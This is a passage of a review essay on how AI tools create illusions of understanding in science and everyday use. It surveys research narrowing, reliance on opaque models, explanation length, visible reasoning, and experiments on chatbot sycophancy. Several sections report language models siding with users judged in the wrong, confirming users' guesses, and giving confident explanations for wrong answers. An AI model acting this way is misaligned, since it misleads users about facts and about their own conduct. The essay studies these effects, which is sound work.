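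All four are meant to increase output and reduce human bias, and Messeri and Crockett think this makes scientists especially likely to trust them. Most research seems objective, calls for deliberation rather than intuition, and involves a high workload, and they cite experiments in which people trusted AI more under each of these conditions.

### Three illusions

The first illusion they warn of is the illusion of explanatory depth, familiar from the experiments with zippers and can openers. In their example, a scientist uses a Quant to model a phenomenon, finds that its predictions are 97% accurate, and concludes that she understands the phenomenon. But an accurate model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data. For instance, because doctors move the sickest patients to certain wards, a model could accurately predict which hospital patients will deteriorate by relying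 mainly on their ward, without explaining anything about the disease.

The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that one is exploring every testable hypothesis when one is exploring only those that AI tools can test. Messeri and Crockett give a precedent from before AI, when social scientists who took up online studies began to use questionnaires more and measure behaviour less, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Similarly, a researcher who studies loneliness with an AI tool that analyses millions of social media posts will test ideas about what lonely people write, and may forget the ideas she could test only by spending time with lonely people.

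The illusion of objectivity takes two forms. An editor might believe that an Arbiter has no standpoint and is therefore impartial. A psychologist might believe that a Surrogate can represent every standpoint, and so treat its answers as those of humanity as a whole. Messeri and Crockett argue that both tools reflect the standpoints of their developers and of the people who wrote their training data.

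### From one scientist to a whole field

The argument then moves from individuals to communities, where people routinely rely on knowledge that others hold and sometimes mistake it for their own. In a 2016 study by Sloman and Rabb, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, although they had no basis for understanding it better. If scientists treat an AI tool as a knowledgeable colleague, they may make the same mistake about the information it holds.

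AI-assisted work spreads because it is faster and attracts more citations. Messeri and Crockett call the result a scientific monoculture, comparing it to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. They distinguish two kinds. In a monoculture of knowing, the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the rest. In a monoculture of knowers, the standpoint built into the tools replaces those of people with different training and lives.

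Errors become harder to notice when research teams share the same AI tool. Building a tool that estimates people's political ideology from their writing, for example, takes dozens or even hundreds of judgments about what to count and which data to use. A team that adopts the finished tool doesn't see those judgments. If every team adopts it, they all inherit the same mistakes, and nobody is left using a different method that might produce a conflicting result. Messeri and Crockett compare this to a time when scientists came from much the same background. Those scientists mistook their shared standpoint for a neutral one, and the bias became visible only once people from other backgrounds joined them.

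This part of the argument claims both that research narrows and that scientists don't realise it. The first claim can be true without the second, since everyone in a field could know it is narrowing and carry on because the narrower work gets the grants. Messeri and Crockett themselves note that competent users who understand their tools can still contribute to a monoculture.

### How much of this rests on evidence

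There is experimental evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth and for the tendency to borrow understanding from others. Messeri and Crockett say that neither is unique to AI. They write that they "anticipate" the illusions of breadth and objectivity, so these two are predictions.

Even for explanatory depth, the experiments they describe mostly involved ordinary people. Their closest evidence about scientists is that researchers who use machine learning often make overoptimistic claims about their models' performance, which they think probably comes from a poor grasp of the limits of prediction. But a scientist can overrate her model's accuracy without overrating her understanding of the phenomenon. They list whether expertise protects against these illusions as an open question. The earlier finding that graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field suggests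 it may not.

Critics in a related debate have raised an objection that could also be made to the step from individuals to communities. In a 2026 essay, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argued that scientists often overestimate how much they understand about the systems they study, whether or not they use AI. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* replies that the essay mistakes the limitations of individuals for failures of the whole scientific system. In another commentary, Haaf et al. complain that the essay sometimes lacks precision, which could itself encourage illusions of understanding.

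The first objection also applies to Messeri and Crockett. Every scientist misunderstands something, but science copes because rival scientists misunderstand different things. Messeri and Crockett would answer that this works only while the rivals use different methods and start from different assumptions, and that a monoculture removes those differences. The strength of that answer depends largely on whether research is narrowing.

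### Whether research is narrowing

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that AI is narrowing the focus of science, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. They then mapped papers as points in a mathematical space, with similar topics close together, and measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered an area 4.63% smaller than samples of other papers. The availability of data appeared to be a major reason for this clustering, since AI is most useful where there is plenty to analyse. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.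 Individual scientists therefore have good reason to keep using AI even if the field as a whole loses by it, much as Messeri and Crockett feared.

However, AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. They could become more alike while the other 99% stayed as varied as before, so the figure doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. The AI papers were also chosen because they mention methods such as neural networks, which may partly explain why they resemble one another. Most of the AI studied was older machine learning. The results for the period since ChatGPT are in the same direction, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

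Grant proposals show research at an earlier stage, and the evidence here concerns recent AI. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated from word patterns how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised. They also ranked the abstracts by how much they differed from what the same US agency had funded the year before. Awards with a lot of AI text ranked about five percentile points lower on this measure than those with little at the National Science Foundation, and about four points lower at the National Institutes of Health.

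Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's proposals with her other proposals, so the result doesn't merely reflect conventional researchers liking chatbots more. Blander wording doesn't seem to explain it either, because the measure barely changed when they had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before these tools were common. But an investigator may use AI mainly for her more routine proposals, in which case the AI would not have made them routine. They present the result as a correlation.

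Studies of the whole literature have found something different. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the terminology of papers in a collection of 2.5 million from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, papers were about as different from one another in 2025 as in 2015. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, but this trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

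The measured diversity of health and life sciences papers fell, and the drop steepened after 2022. This at first seemed to confirm the fear, but much of the drop probably came from journals making their formats more uniform. Many of the phrases the papers shared were standard statements about licensing and about which author did what. After the researchers removed 105 such phrases, the trend was much closer to flat. Anyone who measures the diversity of science by comparing texts could run into the same problem.

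Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, even found signs that research was broadening. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% higher than expected from the earlier trend. Papers in the major fields also became more evenly spread across topics, so scientists were not all moving into the same few areas. Scientists whose prose looked most AI-assisted worked across the widest range of fields, but they had already done so before 2023, and Zheng and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the change.

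Narrowing is clearer when AI systems choose the ideas themselves. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI agents sets of five published papers and asked for new research ideas. The 219,655 ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same research areas. They were also closer to the starting papers than later human work that cited those papers, although the instructions asked for novelty. Four of the five models were small ones that anyone can download. The fifth and most capable, GPT-5.4, showed the largest gap in spread. This gives little reason to expect that greater capability alone will solve the problem, though newer models may behave differently. Scientists also choose among suggestions, so the ideas they pursue may be more varied than the ones an agent gives them.

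Clustered work can still be original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) analysed over a million publications and scored them on measures that combine novelty with citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth. Those that applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in new ways, while those that adapted the AI to their own problem introduced more new concepts. The sample included only papers with ten-year citation counts, so it provides little evidence about chatbots.

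The evidence suggests that research using AI clusters somewhat, especially where data are plentiful, but not that language models have so far narrowed science as a whole. These studies also test only half of the illusion of exploratory breadth, because none measured how widely scientists thought they were searching. A chemist who picks a data-rich problem because AI handles it well may know what she is leaving aside.

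### Relying on what nobody understands

Some philosophers doubt that anything is wrong with depending on AI that one doesn't understand. Scientists have always depended on knowledge held by others, and few could rebuild their own instruments. The dispute began with *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023). On the standard view, Koskinen writes, scientists may depend on work they can't check because they trust the people who did it, and those people can answer for it. With an opaque AI system, there may be nobody who understands what it has learned and can answer for it.

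Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein structures, as a counterexample. He argues that biologists need compelling tests of its reliability for their purpose, carried out properly by trustworthy researchers, but don't need anyone to understand everything the system learned in training. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees with Koskinen that science requires trust between people, but argues that researchers can take responsibility for a system even if they can't see how it works. He thinks she overlooks how much human and AI opacity have in common.

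These replies address Koskinen rather than Messeri and Crockett. They concern when it is reasonable to rely on a system, whereas an illusion of understanding is a mistake about how much one understands. A biologist has no such illusion if she uses a structure from AlphaFold, points to the system's record in tests and admits that she doesn't know why the protein folds that way.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, answer the comparison with human experts more directly. When a scientist relies on a colleague, somebody in the community understands the result and can answer questions about it, which isn't true of an AI result that no human understands. They accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they regard understanding as a separate aim of science, partly because a society that doesn't understand its tools can't tell when they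 have gone wrong. They assume that AI is already better than humans at the core tasks of research, so their argument still applies as models improve.

A related question is whether successful prediction counts as scientific knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) holds that AlphaFold produces knowledge, and abandons the principle that scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues for caution. For a thousand years, astronomers used epicycles (circles whose centres move along larger circles) to predict the movements of the planets without knowing why they moved that way. More recently, an AI model trained on simulated orbits learned to predict them but failed to uncover the underlying laws. Both positions could be right, because predictions may be knowledge worth having even if scientists don't know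 why they come true.

Scholars also disagree about what understanding is. Messeri and Crockett treat explanation as its foundation. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an alternative from the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, for whom understanding something means having an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. A scientist might know from working with a Quant how a cell responds to each of twenty changes, yet be unable to explain why. By Dellsén's standard she understands a good deal, but a test that asked her for a step-by-step explanation would make her look overconfident. Accuracy alone doesn't meet his standard, so the model that relied on hospital wards would still fail. Researchers who want to measure illusions of understanding among scientists will have to decide which kind of understanding they are testing.

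### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics is an unusually clear case because people can be certain that a result is right and still not understand it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal model had produced. Many came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so wrong answers from the AI are not the problem here. But Heidari and Mohseni point out that a mathematician can go through a proof line by line and learn that the result holds without learning why. They call such results verified but not understood.

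Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1977, when Appel and Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. The proof relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether it counted as a proof, and came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof may not have a strategy that any human understands.

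Mathematicians publicly distinguish between having a result and understanding it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, describes understanding as something that mathematics produces alongside its results (quoted in Dahlgren, *The Leiden Declaration*). Dahlgren adds that a correct proof that only AIs understand has limited value. People who insist on this distinction may be less likely to mistake having a result for understanding it, but they could still misjudge how well they understand a particular proof.

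Heidari and Mohseni argue about what mathematicians should understand, but they do not measure how well mathematicians think they understand it. Their account suggests a way to do so. Researchers could ask mathematicians to rate how well they understand a machine-checked proof, then have them identify its key idea, reconstruct the argument without the computer and apply the method to a new problem. Mathematicians might overrate their understanding because certainty that a proof is correct feels like insight into why it is correct, or they might recognize how little they understand because the proof is thousands of lines of unreadable code.

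Heidari and Mohseni want papers with AI-found results to state whether any human can explain why the results hold, so that readers don't assume somebody understands a result when nobody does. Researchers would have to judge their own understanding, and those under an illusion of understanding would claim in good faith to have an explanation they lack. Heidari and Mohseni expect reviewers, examiners and audiences at talks to catch false claims by asking for the explanation.

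## Fluency, explanations and agreement as misleading signals

When colleagues ask a mathematician to explain a proof she doesn't understand, she usually hesitates, skips a step or retreats into generalities. Listeners therefore take a smooth, detailed explanation as a sign of knowledge. This works fairly well among people, but a language model can write such an explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

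How much a cue should change someone's confidence depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones. Bayes' rule expresses this as a ratio:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | answer right) / P(cue | answer wrong)

Suppose a colleague gives a detailed explanation with 80% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones. Because she is four times as likely to explain a right answer this way, a detailed explanation should raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 80%. If a chatbot gives detailed explanations with 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, an explanation shouldn't change the user's confidence at all. If half the chatbot's answers are right, a user who treats its explanations like the colleague's will be 80% confident in answers that have a 50% chance of being right.

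This mistake causes a smaller overestimate when the chatbot is more accurate. If 95% of its answers are right, the same misplaced ratio of 4 raises the user's confidence from 95% to almost 99%, which is 4 points too high instead of 30. But the explanations still won't help her identify wrong answers, because those come with explanations too. A better model can therefore reduce her bias without improving her sensitivity. Most of the experiments below used older models or questions the models often got wrong, which left more room for overestimates.

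To find out whether a cue misleads people, researchers have to vary the cue, keep the quality of the answers the same, and measure both confidence and accuracy. Few experiments do all of this. Studies also measure different beliefs, such as whether the chatbot is right, whether one understands a system, or whether one behaved well in an argument. A cue may affect one of these beliefs without affecting the others.

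### Longer and more fluent answers

People often take the ease with which they read or recall something (processing fluency) as a sign that it is true or that they know it. Chatbots write fluently about almost anything, so we would expect their users to be overconfident. None of the experiments described here tested this directly by giving people the same content in easier and harder prose. The best evidence is about length, a related cue that can make a text look thorough even if it takes more effort to read.

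Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Because the researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overrated them.

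In the first experiment, people read the models' usual explanations and overestimated the models' accuracy. Their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6 for all three models. The models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigned to its own answer, did better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Users don't normally see these probabilities, and the explanations conveyed little of what they showed about which answers were doubtful.

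In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. The shortest explanations were a single sentence of about nine words, others added a brief reason, and the longest were typically between 64 and 115 words. The wording expressed low, medium or high certainty. For one physics question, the shortest and least certain version was "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

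Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was right. The AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentences, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. Each question appeared about equally often in every version and always with the same answer, so differences in the answers' accuracy can't explain the extra confidence.

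Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read superficially and used length as a shortcut. They compare this to a finding about academic peer review, where readers considered longer reviews more informative even when the extra text added nothing new. However, the long explanations in their experiment also gave more reasons than the short ones. Participants may have read those reasons carefully and been unable to fault them, since most knew little about the subjects. The experiment isolates the effect of adding explanation, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of more persuasive reasons. Participants who thought they knew the subject were little better at judging the answers. With GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated their own expertise above 50% had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.58 for the rest, and this difference may be due to chance.

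People were much less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in the same answer beginning with "I am sure". The researchers had generated three levels of certainty for every question, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. When they reanalysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Readers responded to the wording in the same way throughout, so it helped them only when it reflected the quality of the answer.

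Although participants became better at judging the chatbot, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could now tell when an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might write a confident explanation for an answer to which it assigns a low probability. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed responses. The other is that a model generates text one piece at a time, so once it has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be a justification of that answer. The experiments did not test either suggestion.

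### Explanations and acceptance

Researchers in explainable AI, which develops ways to show why a system gave a particular output, hoped explanations would help people notice when the system was wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) questioned the evidence for this. In the earlier studies they reviewed, people did better with explained advice than alone, but the AI on its own would have done better still. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, compared with 87% for the AI alone.

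When the AI is that much better than the person, anything that increases agreement with it will raise accuracy. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, good or bad. If there are only two options and the AI is right 87% of the time, accuracy rises by:

0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 10 = 7.4 points

People have become more accurate without getting any better at telling good advice from bad.

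Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. In their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the US Law School Admission Test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation might highlight the words that had most influenced the AI, and for test questions it was a written argument.

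Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Their accuracy tended to rise when the AI was right and fall when it was wrong, with little net change. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, with or without explanations.

A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how this happens. If a review starts with praise and ends with a complaint, an explanation that highlights only the praise can lead a reader to stop before reaching the complaint. Highlighting the evidence for both verdicts reduced this effect but did slightly worse overall than highlighting the evidence for one.

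One group saw the same kind of advice without explanations, so this experiment isolates the effect of explanations on what people accepted. It is less informative about what they believed. Someone might accept a recommendation because the explanation convinced her, or because it gave her an excuse to stop thinking about the beer review.

Explanations may affect people's trust in a system even when they have little content. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which justifications that conveyed no useful information still affected trust.

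### Understanding the system itself

An explanation can also mislead people about how well they understand the AI. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) by adapting Rozenblit and Keil's experiment on zippers and can openers. They asked people to imagine lending money through a website where an AI predicted how likely each borrower was to default. The AI was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees and was too complicated for a person to follow.

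The explanations showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk from an average of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points. In a random forest, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so even an accurate explanation for that borrower could give a participant the false idea that having dependents always lowers the predicted risk.

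Chromik and colleagues ran one version of their study with 40 people supervised by a moderator and another with 107 people online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | Average rating, moderated | Average rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
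| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, participants predicted what the AI would do in eight new cases. They got 2.85 right on average in the moderated version and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. So people had learned something, but not nearly enough to justify the ratings. On the scale they used, a 4 meant understanding how important each fact about a borrower was relative to the others.

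People got most of the test questions wrong but stayed about as sure of their understanding as before, until the researchers showed them their results. Trying to explain a mechanism lowered ratings in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, but here it did so only in the moderated group, who spent longer on the task. Perhaps predicting a borrower's risk feels manageable even to people who do it badly, whereas people who can't explain how a zipper works notice that they have run out of things to say.

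This is good evidence that people overrated their understanding, since it includes both ratings and test scores, but it is weaker evidence that explanations were the cause. Everyone in the online version saw the predictions first without explanations and then with them, so the rise in ratings from 4.33 to 4.75 may partly reflect the extra time. Participants also didn't take a test before they saw the explanations. Their real understanding may have improved by as much as their ratings did, or more, in which case the explanations would not have increased the error.

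### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots now display some of the reasoning a model generates before answering. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not match the actual computation. Fernandes and colleagues tested its effect in a follow-up to their law-school experiment. In the follow-up, 559 people each solved ten logic problems with AI. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI would get exactly five out of ten right in every group.

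| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Participants' estimate | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Overestimate | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

People who saw the full reasoning overestimated themselves the most because they solved fewer problems and didn't notice. Their estimates were no higher than those of people who saw only answers, so seeing the reasoning doesn't seem to have raised their confidence.

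It is also unclear why they solved fewer. GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group and GPT-5 for the others. Both models got the same number of problems right, but one may have written clearer text or handled follow-up questions better. This group also had to press a button to see the answer, and some may not have pressed it. Any of these differences could have lowered their scores, so the experiment doesn't show that the length of the reasoning caused the drop.

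The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale, but did not significantly change how many problems people solved or how much they overestimated that number. In both groups, people's confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right (AUC 0.59). People who saw summaries also had to rate the reasoning after each problem, which may have affected how they thought about it. With that caveat, the comparison suggests that visible reasoning increases people's trust in the AI but has little effect on how they judge their own performance.

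Fernandes and colleagues see some support for an explanation based on processing fluency. People who saw reasoning found the chatbot more interesting and exciting, and those who found it more exciting overestimated themselves more. Trust no longer clearly predicted overestimation once the analysis accounted for this enjoyment. But finding a chatbot exciting is different from finding its text easy to read, and about 10% of the people who saw the full reasoning complained that it was too long or confusing. Participants also rated their enjoyment after finishing all ten problems, so believing they had done well may have made them enjoy the session more, rather than the other way round.

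### When explanations make checking cheap

Explanations are more useful when they let people check an answer with little effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. When they had people solve mazes with a simulated AI, explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. For example, if an explanation draws a line from the start of the maze to the supposed exit, people can quickly see whether the line passes through a wall.

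This fits the account in terms of ratios. In the mazes, any line to a wrong exit must cross a wall, so a line that crosses none is strong evidence that the answer is right. By contrast, the explanation for a wrong answer to a logic problem can look much like the explanation for a right one, and finding the flaw may take as much work as solving the problem. Participants in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Fernandes and colleagues often faced this difficulty, so their results are compatible with the maze results. Whether an explanation helps seems to depend largely on how easily people can tell a false one from a true one.

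### Agreement as evidence

A person has reason to be more confident in an answer when a friend who thought about the question independently agrees with it. A chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence if the chatbot would have agreed with any answer. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives.

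Their argument concerns a person trying to work out which of several hypotheses is true. After seeing some initial data d₀, she believes each hypothesis h to the degree p(h | d₀). She picks one of them, h\*, and tells the chatbot about it, and the chatbot gives her a new piece of data, d₁. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and draws d₁ from the process that really generates the data. If the true hypothesis is among those she is considering, her belief in it approaches certainty over many rounds. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from p(d | h\*), so it gives her the kind of data she would see if her hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this and updates as before.

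Batista and Griffiths then calculate what happens on average, across all the hypotheses such people might pick and all the data they might receive. They assume that people pick hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them. The overall probability of receiving a given d₁ is then:

Σ p(d₁ | h\*) × p(h\* | d₀), summed over h\*

This is the same as the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel, which leaves:

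average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

On average, people's beliefs do not move towards the truth, yet a person who sticks with one hypothesis and keeps receiving data drawn from that hypothesis becomes increasingly certain of it.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose people are trying to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers and consider only two possibilities: the true rule, "any three even numbers", and a narrower, false one, "even numbers that go up by two". Assume a quarter of the sequences under the true rule go up by two. People start out thinking the two rules are equally likely and then see 2-4-6. This sequence is four times as likely under the narrow rule because it goes up by two, so everyone's belief in that rule rises to 80%.

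Suppose 100 such people each tell a sycophantic chatbot their guess. By the assumption above, 80 of them name the narrow rule and 20 the true one. All 80 receive another sequence that goes up by two, and so do five of the 20. For these 85 people, belief in the narrow rule rises to 94%. The other 15 receive a sequence like 2-8-14, which refutes the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 80% (0.85 × 94%), but 85 people are now more certain of something false. Someone who receives three sequences in a row that go up by two will be 99.6% sure of the narrow rule.

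With an unbiased chatbot, each new sequence has a 75% chance of refuting the narrow rule, so the chance that none of three sequences refutes it is one in 64.

The argument depends on how people choose their guesses. If all 100 named the rule they thought more likely, each would receive a sequence that fitted it, and the average belief in the false rule would rise to 94%. People would then be worse off than the general result suggests. The argument also depends on people mistaking the chatbot's examples for a fair sample. Someone who knew that the chatbot was choosing examples to fit her guess would learn nothing from them and remain at 80%.

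### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with 557 people, using a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. As in the example, the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They then received new sequences from GPT-5.1. The process ran for three rounds. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

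| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who received random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the chatbot without special instructions. Most still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, as it should when new examples keep contradicting their guesses. Almost all of those chatbot users failed, and they became slightly more confident.

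This experiment isolates the cue better than most because the researchers controlled how the chatbot chose its examples and measured both confidence and success. The effects on confidence are large and clear, but the effects on discovery are less certain, apart from the advantage of random sequences. The difference in discovery rates between sequences that fitted people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be due to chance. People who received random sequences were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating than those whose sequences fitted their guesses (16% against 2%), which may have affected the averages.

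Another group used a chatbot that was told to praise participants' thinking and make them feel intelligent, but was not told which sequences to choose. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery doesn't seem to have made things worse than the chatbot's normal behaviour. This fits the argument that the harm comes from the evidence the chatbot selects rather than from compliments.

Every sequence that the researchers meant to fit a participant's guess also satisfied the true rule, so participants in that group could be misled without receiving false information. A chatbot that never makes a factual error could produce the same effect by choosing which true examples to show. It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. GPT-5.1's users did about as badly as participants who were deliberately given confirming sequences, and Batista and Griffiths infer from this that the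 model tends to confirm people's guesses. They suggest that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. A user who asked it for counterexamples might have done better.

### Flattering advice

People have no attachment to the rule in the number task, so agreement may matter more when the question is about themselves. Batista and Griffiths describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. They were also more willing to use it again and thought its responses were of higher quality.

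Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

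The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers instructed the model to treat the actions of half of the participants as reasonable and morally acceptable, and those of the other half as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

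On a seven-point scale, people who received chatbot responses approving of their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who received disapproving responses. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They considered the responses better, trusted the chatbot 8 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

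These results don't show how much approval raised people's opinion of themselves, because the comparison chatbot was disapproving rather than neutral. Some or all of the difference may have come from its disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral responses as approval.

The live conversations also don't show which participants were right about their own conflicts. Some may have behaved well, in which case the disapproving chatbot was the one that misled them. The other two experiments partly solve this problem by having participants imagine themselves in one of four disputes in which the Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants then read either an approving or a disapproving response. Those who read the approving response rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right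 than those who read the disapproving one, which put them further from the forum's verdict. That verdict is an imperfect standard because it reflects the opinions of one online community.

These two experiments also help to show that the verdict itself swayed people, rather than the response's tone or supposed author. In one, the researchers varied whether the response sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and this made no significant difference to how right people thought they were. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the response and others that an AI had. People trusted the response more when told a person had written it, but the label didn't significantly change how far the response swayed them.

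It can be reasonable to trust an adviser more because she agrees, since a competent adviser should agree with a well-founded view more often than an incompetent one would. But this holds only if the adviser's verdict depends on the facts of the case, and in these experiments the researchers had fixed it in advance. Participants didn't seem to notice. In their comments, they called the approving chatbot objective and unbiased about as often as the disapproving one.

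Because people prefer responses that agree with them, agreement may also become a less reliable cue over time. Developers train models on people's ratings of responses. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this has already made models more sycophantic, and Steyvers and colleagues suspect that it has made explanations too convincing. If users rate a response higher for agreeing with them, whether or not the users are right, training on those ratings will make models agree with them more often when they are wrong.

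## Misjudging how well one did with AI help

Long explanations and agreement can make people overrate a chatbot's answers. People who hand in those answers as their own may also overrate how well they did. Fernandes and colleagues measured both beliefs in two experiments with law-school problems (*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, 2026). In the second experiment, people who worked without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people who used it, although news coverage presented the results as evidence that AI makes people overconfident.

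### Overrating oneself or overrating the AI

In the first experiment, participants predicted how many of the 20 problems they would solve with GPT-4o's help and how many GPT-4o would solve on its own. They answered the same questions again at the end. The researchers also ran GPT-4o alone 100 times to find its real score.

| | Belief beforehand | Belief afterwards | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
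| Participants' score with GPT-4o | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| GPT-4o's score on its own | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

By the end, participants overestimated their own score by 3.5 problems and GPT-4o's by 4.1. The error about their own score splits into two parts:

error about own score = error about the AI's score + error about the difference between the two scores

3.5 = 4.1 − 0.6

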